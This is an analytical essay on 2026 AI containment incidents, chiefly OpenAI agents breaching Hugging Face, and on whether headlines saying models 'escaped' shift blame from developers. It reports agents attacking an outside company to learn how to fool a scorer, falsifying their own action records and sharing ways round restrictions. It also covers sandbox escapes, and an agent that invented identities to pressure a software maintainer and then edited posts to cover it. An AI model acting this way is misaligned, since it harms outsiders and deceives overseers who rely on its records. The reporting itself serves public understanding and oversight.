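Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. But the security researcher Jake Williams called the breach a control failure and said that a model able to do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox", Tom's Hardware reported, citing TechCrunch. It is still unclear whether anyone will have to pay for the breach. In August,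 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days there in July and August. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

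The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were after the test solutions, and the Center for AI Safety repeated this. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They were worried that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The investigators told Fortune that the agents attacked mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

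By August OpenAI had mostly accepted this view. It still described looking up solutions as a primary driver, but it acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy the scorer. The agents were also wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

The difference matters because trying to fool the scorer is more deceptive than stealing the answers. Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. The trials were small, and in the reasoning the investigators read, the agents were always trying to fool the scorer, never a human. But humans rely on the same records, so falsifying them could mislead people too. Virus laboratories don't have this problem,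 because an air-pressure gauge may break but a virus can't tamper with it.

The investigation is much less useful for judging the company's conduct. OpenAI set the dates it covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, most of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The agreed scope left out the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR wrote that it had noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because three people could not read so many long transcripts without AI help. They called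 that help "often-unreliable".

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in air crash investigations. This seems fair. METR can confirm a good deal about what the models did, but the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI itself and from Reuters' anonymous sources. Those sources said in July that agents had been leaving notes on how to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI's later account of the message board supports this.

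### How well the comparison fits

| Part | In a virus leak | In the July 2026 breach | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Sealed rooms, filters, drains | A sandbox meant to keep agents off the internet | Good |
| Lapse | A fault that staff missed or left unrepaired | Misread warnings and a partial repair | Good |
| Outsiders | Neighbours who never accepted the risk | Hugging Face and users of other services | Good |
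| Discovery | Often after people or animals fall ill | After the victim had stopped the attack | Good |
| Keeper | The institute | OpenAI | Good |
| Dangerous thing | An organism without aims | Agents trying to pass a test | Poor |
| Release | The organism gets out | Commands got out, but apparently not the model's weights | Poor |
| Spread | Possible long after the leak | Ended when the companies cut access and stopped the tests | Poor |

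The parts of the lab-leak comparison that fit well concern OpenAI's duty to others. Pirbright is probably the closest precedent, since people there also knew about a weak point before anything reached the neighbours. OpenAI prefers to call the incident a "warning shot", as does one of the outside investigators in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The phrase describes well what the incident means for the rest of the industry, but it implies that no harm was done, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers.

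Unlike a virus, the agents reasoned about what they were doing. They knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. One of them noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. A few called the attack unethical and left the message board, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. The attackers were also fairly careful. Forlini reports that the agent at Hugging Face ran destructive cloud commands only as simulations. OpenAI is no less responsible for the sandbox, but people can also blame the agents, especially when reports say that the model "escaped".

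The comparison to a pathogen's release fits this incident less well than the headlines suggest. The model normally runs outside the sandbox, which only carries out the model's actions. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face and brought back data and passwords, but OpenAI's account of what they took doesn't include the agents' own weights. Escaped weights would have been much closer to an escaped pathogen.

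This weakness in the comparison does little to excuse OpenAI. The company could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test, but didn't because it hadn't noticed the attack. Slow detection is therefore a more serious failing here than in a biological leak, where early detection may only reduce the damage.

Information spread between agents, although no model did. Agents that found the message board picked up methods and aims from the agents already there. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group had not removed the danger. The remaining danger was a little like contamination, and removing it meant rebuilding the affected systems.

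### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a sandbox and reached the internet during a safety test. The researcher running the test found out from an unexpected email the model had sent. A footnote to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that this was not a full escape from containment, because the model hadn't shown that it could reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. It would need the weights to operate independently of the company.

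By that standard, the July breach wasn't a full escape either, although it went further, since OpenAI's agents did get into internal systems.

The Mythos episode hardly counts as a leak, because the researchers had told the model to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) mentions this instruction but also says that the model reached the internet "without authorisation", which is an odd description of something it was told to attempt. The episode is more like a biosafety team asking an engineer to look for gaps in a sealed room, where finding one is useful to the team.

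The model did one thing nobody had asked for when it posted details of its success on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists this among several reckless or unauthorised actions by early versions of the model. It is evidence of misalignment, and the only thing leaked was information about the exploit.

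### Tests with an open connection

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but they were supposed to attack only the simulation. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

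In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

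AISI said this was not a case of a model escaping its sandbox. "Leak" is the wrong word because there was no barrier between the agents and the internet. A better comparison would be a field trial in which researchers deliberately release an organism outdoors and it turns up where they didn't expect it. The people running such a trial can still be at fault. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited the question quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people.

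Responsibility is harder to assign here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, but a government body chose the conditions and ran the tests. The companies deserve some of the blame, since they trained models that would deceive strangers to finish a task. But AISI isn't certain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within the rules. Someone who hears only that AI models "got out" would probably blame the companies for all of it.

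These tests also produced a minor incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token for the software site GitHub that another company's agent had left in public view. OpenAI (2026) reported this in a statement of 4 August on tests by outside partners.

The same statement covers an incident that fits the word "leak" better than almost any other, although it drew much less attention. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, was running hacking exercises that were meant to be cut off from the internet, and it told the models they had no internet access. But someone had set up the test environment wrongly, and the connection was open. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

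In this case the model was not trying to get out and needed no skill to do so. Human error left a barrier missing, nobody noticed, and a third party's website was harmed. This is very close to the usual account of the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. However, the party responsible for containment was again not the developer, so even a close match doesn't settle how much OpenAI is to blame.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

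After the July breach, OpenAI promised stronger isolation and more monitoring, and it paused some training while it made these changes. On 20 September another research model got onto the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system's security further.

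TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the company's "kill switch failed". OpenAI said, in less dramatic terms, that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

The September incident was a leak in the modest sense of the US select-agent rules, because the model got past a barrier meant to contain it. There is no sign that the chatbot service was damaged, so the incident lacks the harm to an outsider that makes the July breach such a strong case for developer responsibility. In another respect it reflects worse on OpenAI, which by then knew that its models would exploit a gap in a barrier. But OpenAI also reacted far more strongly to this much smaller event, much as a laboratory might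 close after a minor spill, which is roughly what its neighbours would want.

In October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer give its frontier models live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). That rule alone wouldn't have prevented the September incident, because the agent in that run wasn't supposed to have live access either.

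## Whether saying "the model escaped" shifts blame from the developer

Most people learned of the July 2026 breach from headlines, many of which described the models as acting. CNBC's headline was "OpenAI cyber models broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face". The Associated Press article *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) described an AI system that "acts on its own". Linguists call such wording agentive because the grammar makes the AI the agent, the one performing the action. The sentence may still name OpenAI, but it leaves out what OpenAI did or neglected to do.

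### The case against "rogue" and "escaped"

Several critics thought this wording shifted blame away from OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, complained that OpenAI wasn't admitting it had messed up an experiment. He took its message to be "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model", and thought reporters on deadline had copied this framing from the press release. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing the guardrails, using a poor sandbox and monitoring the models too little to shut them down.

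Klingebiel's paraphrase may be unfair to OpenAI. Ortutay and colleagues wrote that the company "blamed rogue AI models", but "rogue" may be their own word, since they put quotation marks around other words of OpenAI's, such as "unprecedented", and not around that one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said OpenAI had contacted his company to take responsibility. Still, a company can accept responsibility and also benefit from coverage that makes its product look formidable. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought OpenAI had shown off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible.

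Kamal Ahmed's Fortune column *'Going rogue'* (2026) extended the complaint to other words. He wrote that models now "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" when they merely malfunction. He argued that if the public thinks AI agents act autonomously, their developers' responsibility fades, which is convenient for the companies. He quoted Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who believes this language makes controlling AI even harder. Seth also acknowledged that people naturally use such words because the systems are so complicated.

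Ahmed borrowed the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who used it slightly differently. She meant that designers, deployers and business customers can each pass responsibility to the next, which they could do without mentioning a rogue machine.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warned in May 2026, before the breach, that human-like terms can shift perceived agency away from developers. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who called such framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures". After the breach, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an advice column for journalists, addressed the same concern.

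These critics say the wording misdescribes what happened. They also predict that it will lead readers to blame the company less. Anyone can check the first claim by comparing a headline with the record of the breach, but testing the second requires experiments.

### What the models did without instructions

Platformer's newsletter column *A big week for AI denialism* makes a good case against the critics on accuracy, though its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. After the breach, people on the social network Bluesky told him that it was a marketing stunt, or that a model has no intent beyond what its prompt contains. He agreed that attributing intentions to a model can excuse the people who built it, but argued that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling it. In his account, OpenAI left its models unattended for days, and they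 broke into another company because they had learned in training to go to great lengths to achieve objectives.

The record mostly supports him. OpenAI ordered a hacking test, but nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Seth told the BBC that Anthropic's agents had been doing "exactly what human beings told them to do". That description may fit the case he had in mind, but it doesn't fit the July breach or the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. A headline such as "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face" would name the company, but it would also suggest that somebody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

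Denying that models take steps of their own could even weaken the case against OpenAI. The company needs a strong sandbox and constant monitoring because models sometimes do things they weren't instructed to do. If they only followed instructions, OpenAI could contain them by writing better ones.

A writer can describe what the model did and also blame the developer. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) focuses on the models in its headline, but its summary line faults their designers for failing to account for what the models could do. People who saw only the headline missed the criticism of the designers.

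### A toppled candle and a chatbot doctor

The prediction that wording shifts blame comes from research on ordinary accidents. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two descriptions of the same fire. In one, Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin, toppled a candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, she reached for the napkin, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. People who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more and held her liable for more of the cost. Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result.

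"The model escaped" leaves out what the developer did, much as "the candle toppled" leaves out what Mrs. Smith did. But some people do blame an AI, whereas hardly anyone would blame a candle. The wording might therefore help the developer both by omitting its role and by giving readers something else to blame. Or it might have very little effect, since most readers presumably know that someone made the model.

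Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the idea with a story about an AI. In the story, Dr. A.I., a language model made by a company called Health A.I., recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital, and one died. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished the study and could recall the story's main points.

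In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error". In the version that treated the AI as an instrument, the company had created and designed it, the advice drew on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated". The students then rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients each were, from 1 to 100. They could have taken "responsible" to mean causing the outcome, deserving blame for it or owing payment.

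| Average responsibility | Agentive wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company was judged the most responsible under both wordings, and its average was slightly higher under the agentive one. Judging by these averages, agentive wording did not reduce the blame placed on the company.

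Petersen and Almor put little weight on the averages because many students had chosen exactly 0, 50 or 100. They instead used a statistical model that relied on the order of the ratings, not the distances between them, and accounted for how much experience with AI each student reported. In this model, agentive wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility (p = 0.036). If the wording made no difference, an effect at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 28. Agentive wording also raised ratings of the AI's responsibility, but only among students with little experience of AI.

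This is weak evidence that agentive wording protects companies from blame. The medians, 72 and 71, show no drop either, and about 15% of students gave the company the full 100 under each wording, although a model of this kind can detect a real effect that averages miss. Petersen and Almor also compared several models and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make p-values too low.

They also report, puzzlingly, that the drop in the company's responsibility was larger among students who knew more about AI. But in their model, the coefficient for wording and the coefficient for how its effect changes with experience have opposite signs, which normally means that the effect shrinks and then reverses as experience grows. Agentive wording may have helped the company with some students and hurt it with others, which would explain why the averages barely moved.

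The story also differed from a headline in that both versions named the company and ended with the victims' families preparing to sue it, so any attentive student would have seen who might have to pay. The wording might have a larger effect in a headline that mentioned neither the company nor a lawsuit. Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording is dangerous because it can lead even experienced people to excuse AI companies, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong.

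Critics of the phrase "the model escaped" are right that companies have a reason to like it. In 2024 Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about a fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

### When the story includes the developer's failure

Another way to study the question is to vary what the AI and the people around it did, and ask readers whom they blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such studies, conducted online with British and American adults, all using stories about a fictional hack of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it had caused the harm and how much blame it deserved.

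In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to rob the bank's customers. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. In one version of the second study, Brown told the AI to break into the accounts, and participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Changing who chose the crime shifted Brown's blame by about 40 points and the AI's by more than 25, and no study of wording has found an effect close to that size.

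These stories left out the company that made the AI, but the fourth study included it. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had learned in testing that its AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the AI chose to hack after Brown left it running and went grocery shopping, and the developer had done too little safety testing.

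| | Brown ordered the hack: cause | Brown ordered the hack: blame | The AI chose the hack: cause | The AI chose the hack: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Brown | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. They also judged the developer to be at least as much a cause of the harm as the AI, though that difference fell just short of significance. A sentence in the paper's discussion seems to imply that participants blamed the AI more, but the average blame ratings in the paper are higher for the developer.

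That version described the AI in about the most agentive terms possible. The AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" that hacking was the best way to make money. Participants still gave the developer a blame rating of 82, presumably because they also read what the developer had failed to do.

The result counts against the simplest form of the critics' worry, that blame is a fixed quantity and any given to the AI is taken from the company. Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to the story left the AI's ratings about the same, while Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36. People seemed to divide blame among the humans and judge the AI separately. But the two versions were rated by groups recruited for different studies, with average ages of about 38 and 46, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

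The study doesn't rule out that describing an AI as acting on its own weakens accountability. The developer's conduct and Brown's both differed between the two versions, so a small reduction in blame caused by the AI's independence could have gone unnoticed. No group read the same facts with the AI's role played down. A reader who learns only that a model escaped also won't know that anyone skimped on testing.

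Another of their studies swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. They blamed the AI, but less than they blamed a person.

Their last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown asked only for money, as before, yet his rating as a cause halved, from 51 to 25. These ratings also came from separately recruited groups. If the drop is real, describing an AI's machinery in more detail can make the nearest human seem less important. OpenAI's reports on the breach describe a lot of such machinery, including many agents and a shared message board. But the study didn't include a developer, so it can't show whether a developer's rating would fall as Brown's did.

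Earlier research also found people blaming humans and machines at once. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,153 participants assigned high blame to both the developers and the users of AI systems that made harmful decisions. Whether participants also blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought so blamed it as much as the humans, and the rest did not blame it. A single headline saying "the model escaped" is unlikely to change whether someone thinks it makes sense to blame a machine.

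One result supports the critics. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. Agentive wording could therefore shift blame if it makes readers see more of a mind in the AI, which it probably can. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a study of 470 people, found that short videos presenting language models as companions changed which mental capacities viewers thought the models had, but it did not measure blame.

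### Where blame goes when nobody can sue the AI

Blaming an AI creates a practical problem in court, because an AI can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four stories: a scam with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI that deleted a business's files. They divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

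About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror gave 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the files and declined to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Klingebiel and Ahmed fear this reaction. But nearly two-thirds of the jurors never blamed the AI, even though the form offered it as a choice.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company and the user. Jurors did this differently, even three who had all at first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

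| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who moved the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror who spread it in proportion to the existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror who moved it to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The last juror's company ended up with less fault than it had when the AI was taking some of it.

How often this happens depends on how much of the AI's blame one thinks the company should take. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee, then some blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If it is acceptable to divide the AI's share among everyone else in proportion to their existing shares, the figure is 27%. The lower figure better indicates whether jurors favoured the company, because it counts only verdicts in which the company's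 share fell relative to those of the other people involved. Some jurors instead shifted blame towards the company on principle. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

When blame shifts from an AI to its user or the victim, the victim may recover less money. In some American states, a victim's own fault reduces the damages or rules them out, and a user who is assigned the AI's share of the liability may be unable to pay it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full award from either. This rule wouldn't help when the blame shifts to the victim.

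Fewer parties could be blamed for the July breach, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the test, which made it developer, deployer and user at once. Anyone who didn't blame the models could blame only OpenAI, its staff, or outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose systems had weaknesses. Blame could shift more easily in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because the institute hadn't built the models.

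Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their stories, but they measured how far each juror saw everyday AI systems as having human-like abilities and feelings. This was at most weakly linked to blaming the AI. Petersen and Almor likewise found that a general tendency to see human traits in non-human things didn't predict their students' answers. These findings make it less likely that agentive wording has a large effect by making AI seem human, although the grammar could still influence readers who don't believe that a machine has a mind.

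### Human-like descriptions without an accident

The largest experiment on wording found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans recruited between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about AI, in either a human-like or a plain version. For example, where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

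Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in short stories of AI-related harm. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours, and a customer arrived to find the restaurant closed.

Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or negligible. The data favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility, both for articles on language models and for articles on recommendation systems. They also favoured no effect on the AI's responsibility when Hou and colleagues combined the two kinds of article.

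A different group of 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a few minutes of reading can change people's opinions. But even these articles didn't noticeably change where participants ranked the developer. Perhaps people's views about who should be held responsible for AI are fairly settled. A ranking of three parties can also miss small changes, since a person can blame a company somewhat less and still rank it first.

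This experiment differs from the dispute over headlines mainly because its articles explained how AI works and didn't describe an accident. Both groups judged the same stories of harm, in the same words. Hou and colleagues therefore tested whether human-like language affects readers' later judgments about other incidents, and it seems not to. They didn't test whether "the model escaped" changes how people judge that escape. They note that small effects might build up if people encounter such language every day.

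### What Britons said about the breaches

In August 2026, YouGov asked the British public who is most responsible when AI systems under test get onto the internet and into other organisations' computers.

| Who bears the most responsibility? | Share of Britons |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
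| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

By then Britons had seen weeks of stories about rogue and escaping models, and more than half still named the company. YouGov itself wrote of "rogue AI outbreaks". If describing a model as acting on its own reliably made people forget the developer, this result would be surprising.

But the poll can't measure the effect of wording, because it had no comparison group that had read other headlines. The figure might have been 65% without the headlines respondents had read. The listed answers add up to 99%, so respondents apparently couldn't blame the AI itself, and some who picked the company may have preferred to. The answer blaming the company also reminded people that it had "built and deployed" the system, which a headline like "the model escaped" doesn't do.

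The public had a clearer view on who should pay. Some 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

Stories about laboratory leaks often feature a careless worker, such as the technician who removed the filter at Sverdlovsk. Comparing an AI accident to a lab leak might therefore move blame from the company to its staff. 14% of respondents already put most of the responsibility on individual researchers or engineers, rising to 21% among Britons over 65.

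### One headline in four versions

CNBC's headline is an example of how much a few words can matter. The four versions below describe the same event, and each names OpenAI.

| Headline | What it asserts about OpenAI | Predicted effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue OpenAI model hacks Hugging Face | The model was OpenAI's | They blame the model more and OpenAI less |
| OpenAI model escapes test and hacks Hugging Face | OpenAI was testing the model and keeping it confined | They blame the model, but some wonder how it got out |
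| Lab leak at OpenAI: AI model hacks Hugging Face | The danger came from inside OpenAI | They suspect carelessness by OpenAI or its staff |
| OpenAI fails to contain AI model that hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI was supposed to hold the model and did not | They blame OpenAI most |

"Rogue" is the term most favorable to the company. It describes the model's character without mentioning barriers, so a reader could see the hack as something like a crime by an employee. It also implies disobedience, which is only partly right. The agents knew they were going beyond their test, but OpenAI had asked them to hack.

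The word "escapes" implies more about the developer than Ahmed allows. Nothing can escape unless someone was confining it, so the word implies a barrier and someone who built it. People who read that a prisoner has escaped usually ask what the guards were doing. But the headline could describe a brilliant breakout from a good sandbox or an easy one from a bad sandbox, so readers still have to ask how good the barrier was.

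"Lab leak" attributes no action to the model. A leak implies a faulty container, so the phrase directs attention to the laboratory without naming anyone who failed. It is the least accurate of the four phrases about the model, which searched for a way out, and it reminds readers of COVID-19 and their political views about it.

"Fails to contain" is the only version that makes the company's failure the main point, and it still makes clear that the model did the hacking. It therefore answers both Klingebiel's and Platformer's objections. It doesn't establish blame, because a careful company can also fail. A reporter could have defended it in July, since the models had plainly got out, but "OpenAI carelessly releases hacking model" would have required the evidence of missed warnings that OpenAI published in August.

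None of the experiments above tested the four predicted effects, because none compared "rogue", "escaped", "leak" and "failed to contain" as descriptions of the same incident. The word "rogue" appears in one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, about an AI that tells a man to break into bank accounts. Participants blamed the man far more than the AI, but no comparison group read the story without the word. The prediction about "rogue" has slight support from Petersen and Almor, whose averages point the other way. The prediction about "fails to contain" has better support, because Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily once they knew what it had neglected, though they learned this from a paragraph of facts rather than from a single verb in a headline.

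To test this properly, researchers would need to show each participant one of the four headlines at random and ask separately whether OpenAI caused the harm, deserved blame for it and should pay for it. Some groups would also need to read the full article. If a paragraph about missed warnings leads those groups to blame the company equally whichever headline they saw, the headline matters mainly for people who read no further.

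## How commentators with opposed views on COVID-19 used the comparison

Two commentators who compared the AI breaches of 2026 to laboratory leaks disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Joe Borelli, a Republican, blames gain-of-function research and Anthony Fauci. He made the comparison in the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, on 30 August. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, who made it in her newsletter on 20 October, thinks the virus came from animals at a market in Wuhan. Both want outside oversight of AI companies.

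### Borelli and the "expert class"

Borelli says at the start that he isn't "a science guy" and that he is an avid user of AI. He argues from what happened, as he sees it, when the country left a risky technology to its "expert class", rather than from technical knowledge of viruses or software. He likens Fauci's enthusiasm for gain-of-function research to that of teenagers who throw a firework down a manhole to see what will happen. He thinks developers are pushing AI with as little restraint. He suggests that people who now ask why the government funded the virus research without adequate safeguards should ask the same questions about AI.

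Borelli applies the phrase "lab leaks" to two incidents. It fits the Hugging Face breach fairly well. The other incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake people, apparently comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July. The phrase fits that incident badly because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Borelli also wrongly places it before the Hugging Face breach, though the tests took place about two weeks after. He says the model used its false identities against its "human overlords", but the agent in those tests used them to pressure an outside software maintainer. He admits that he is simplifying.

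Borelli names the man he blames for the pandemic, but he is much vaguer about AI. He mentions "ambitious programmers" who have no real sense of where the technology may land. He criticises no AI executive by name and doesn't say what OpenAI should have done differently. He says two models hacked Hugging Face on "their own initiative", and concludes that AI models acted autonomously. Critics such as Kamal Ahmed expect this sort of wording to excuse developers. Borelli doesn't quite excuse them, because he goes on to demand rules for the companies, but he doesn't tell readers that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and let the test continue.

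He may not have known about the warnings. He had probably written most of his article before OpenAI published its account of them on 26 August, since he calls Fauci's Senate hearing of 29 July "last week's". But he didn't need that account to find fault with the company. The Washington Examiner, which ran his article, also ran a news story, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, that quoted the cybersecurity expert Junade Ali. Ali made a better case against OpenAI than Borelli did by pointing out that an agent built for hacking had indirect access to the internet.

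The COVID-19 reference mainly helps Borelli make AI regulation acceptable to Republicans. He concedes that "no Republican likes to take the lead on increasing government regulation", but offers President Trump's curbs on gain-of-function funding as proof that a Republican president will step in when he has to. A conservative who approved of those curbs can approve of rules for AI without feeling he has changed sides. A comparison with Chernobyl or a chemical plant would have conveyed the danger, but it wouldn't have given Borelli this precedent.

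He praises the funding ban for recognising the true harms of the research, but writes in the next paragraph that the government should never take "that same extreme approach" to AI. He doesn't explain why a technology that reminds him of the cause of a pandemic should be treated less strictly, though he presumably thinks AI is more useful. He also doesn't mention that Trump's policy works by withdrawing federal money, while private investors pay for most AI development. A government that wanted to restrain OpenAI would therefore need another method.

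Borelli wants the government to make companies report AI incidents, so that the public no longer relies on "the goodwill of Silicon Valley". He also wants Trump to extend an executive order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. Eventually, he writes, the country may need to "pace" AI development with speed limits and brakes. He argues that this would be futile unless China did the same, so he urges Trump to raise it with Xi Jinping, as Reagan negotiated with the Soviets. He suggests that a Nobel Peace Prize might follow.

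Borelli takes the proposal about pace mainly from people in the AI industry rather than from virology. He cites a statement by 1,370 employees of AI companies who fear that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and he also quotes Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. He trusts AI experts who say their own field is dangerous, so he doesn't distrust experts in general. He is angry with Fauci partly because he thinks Fauci never said this about his own field.

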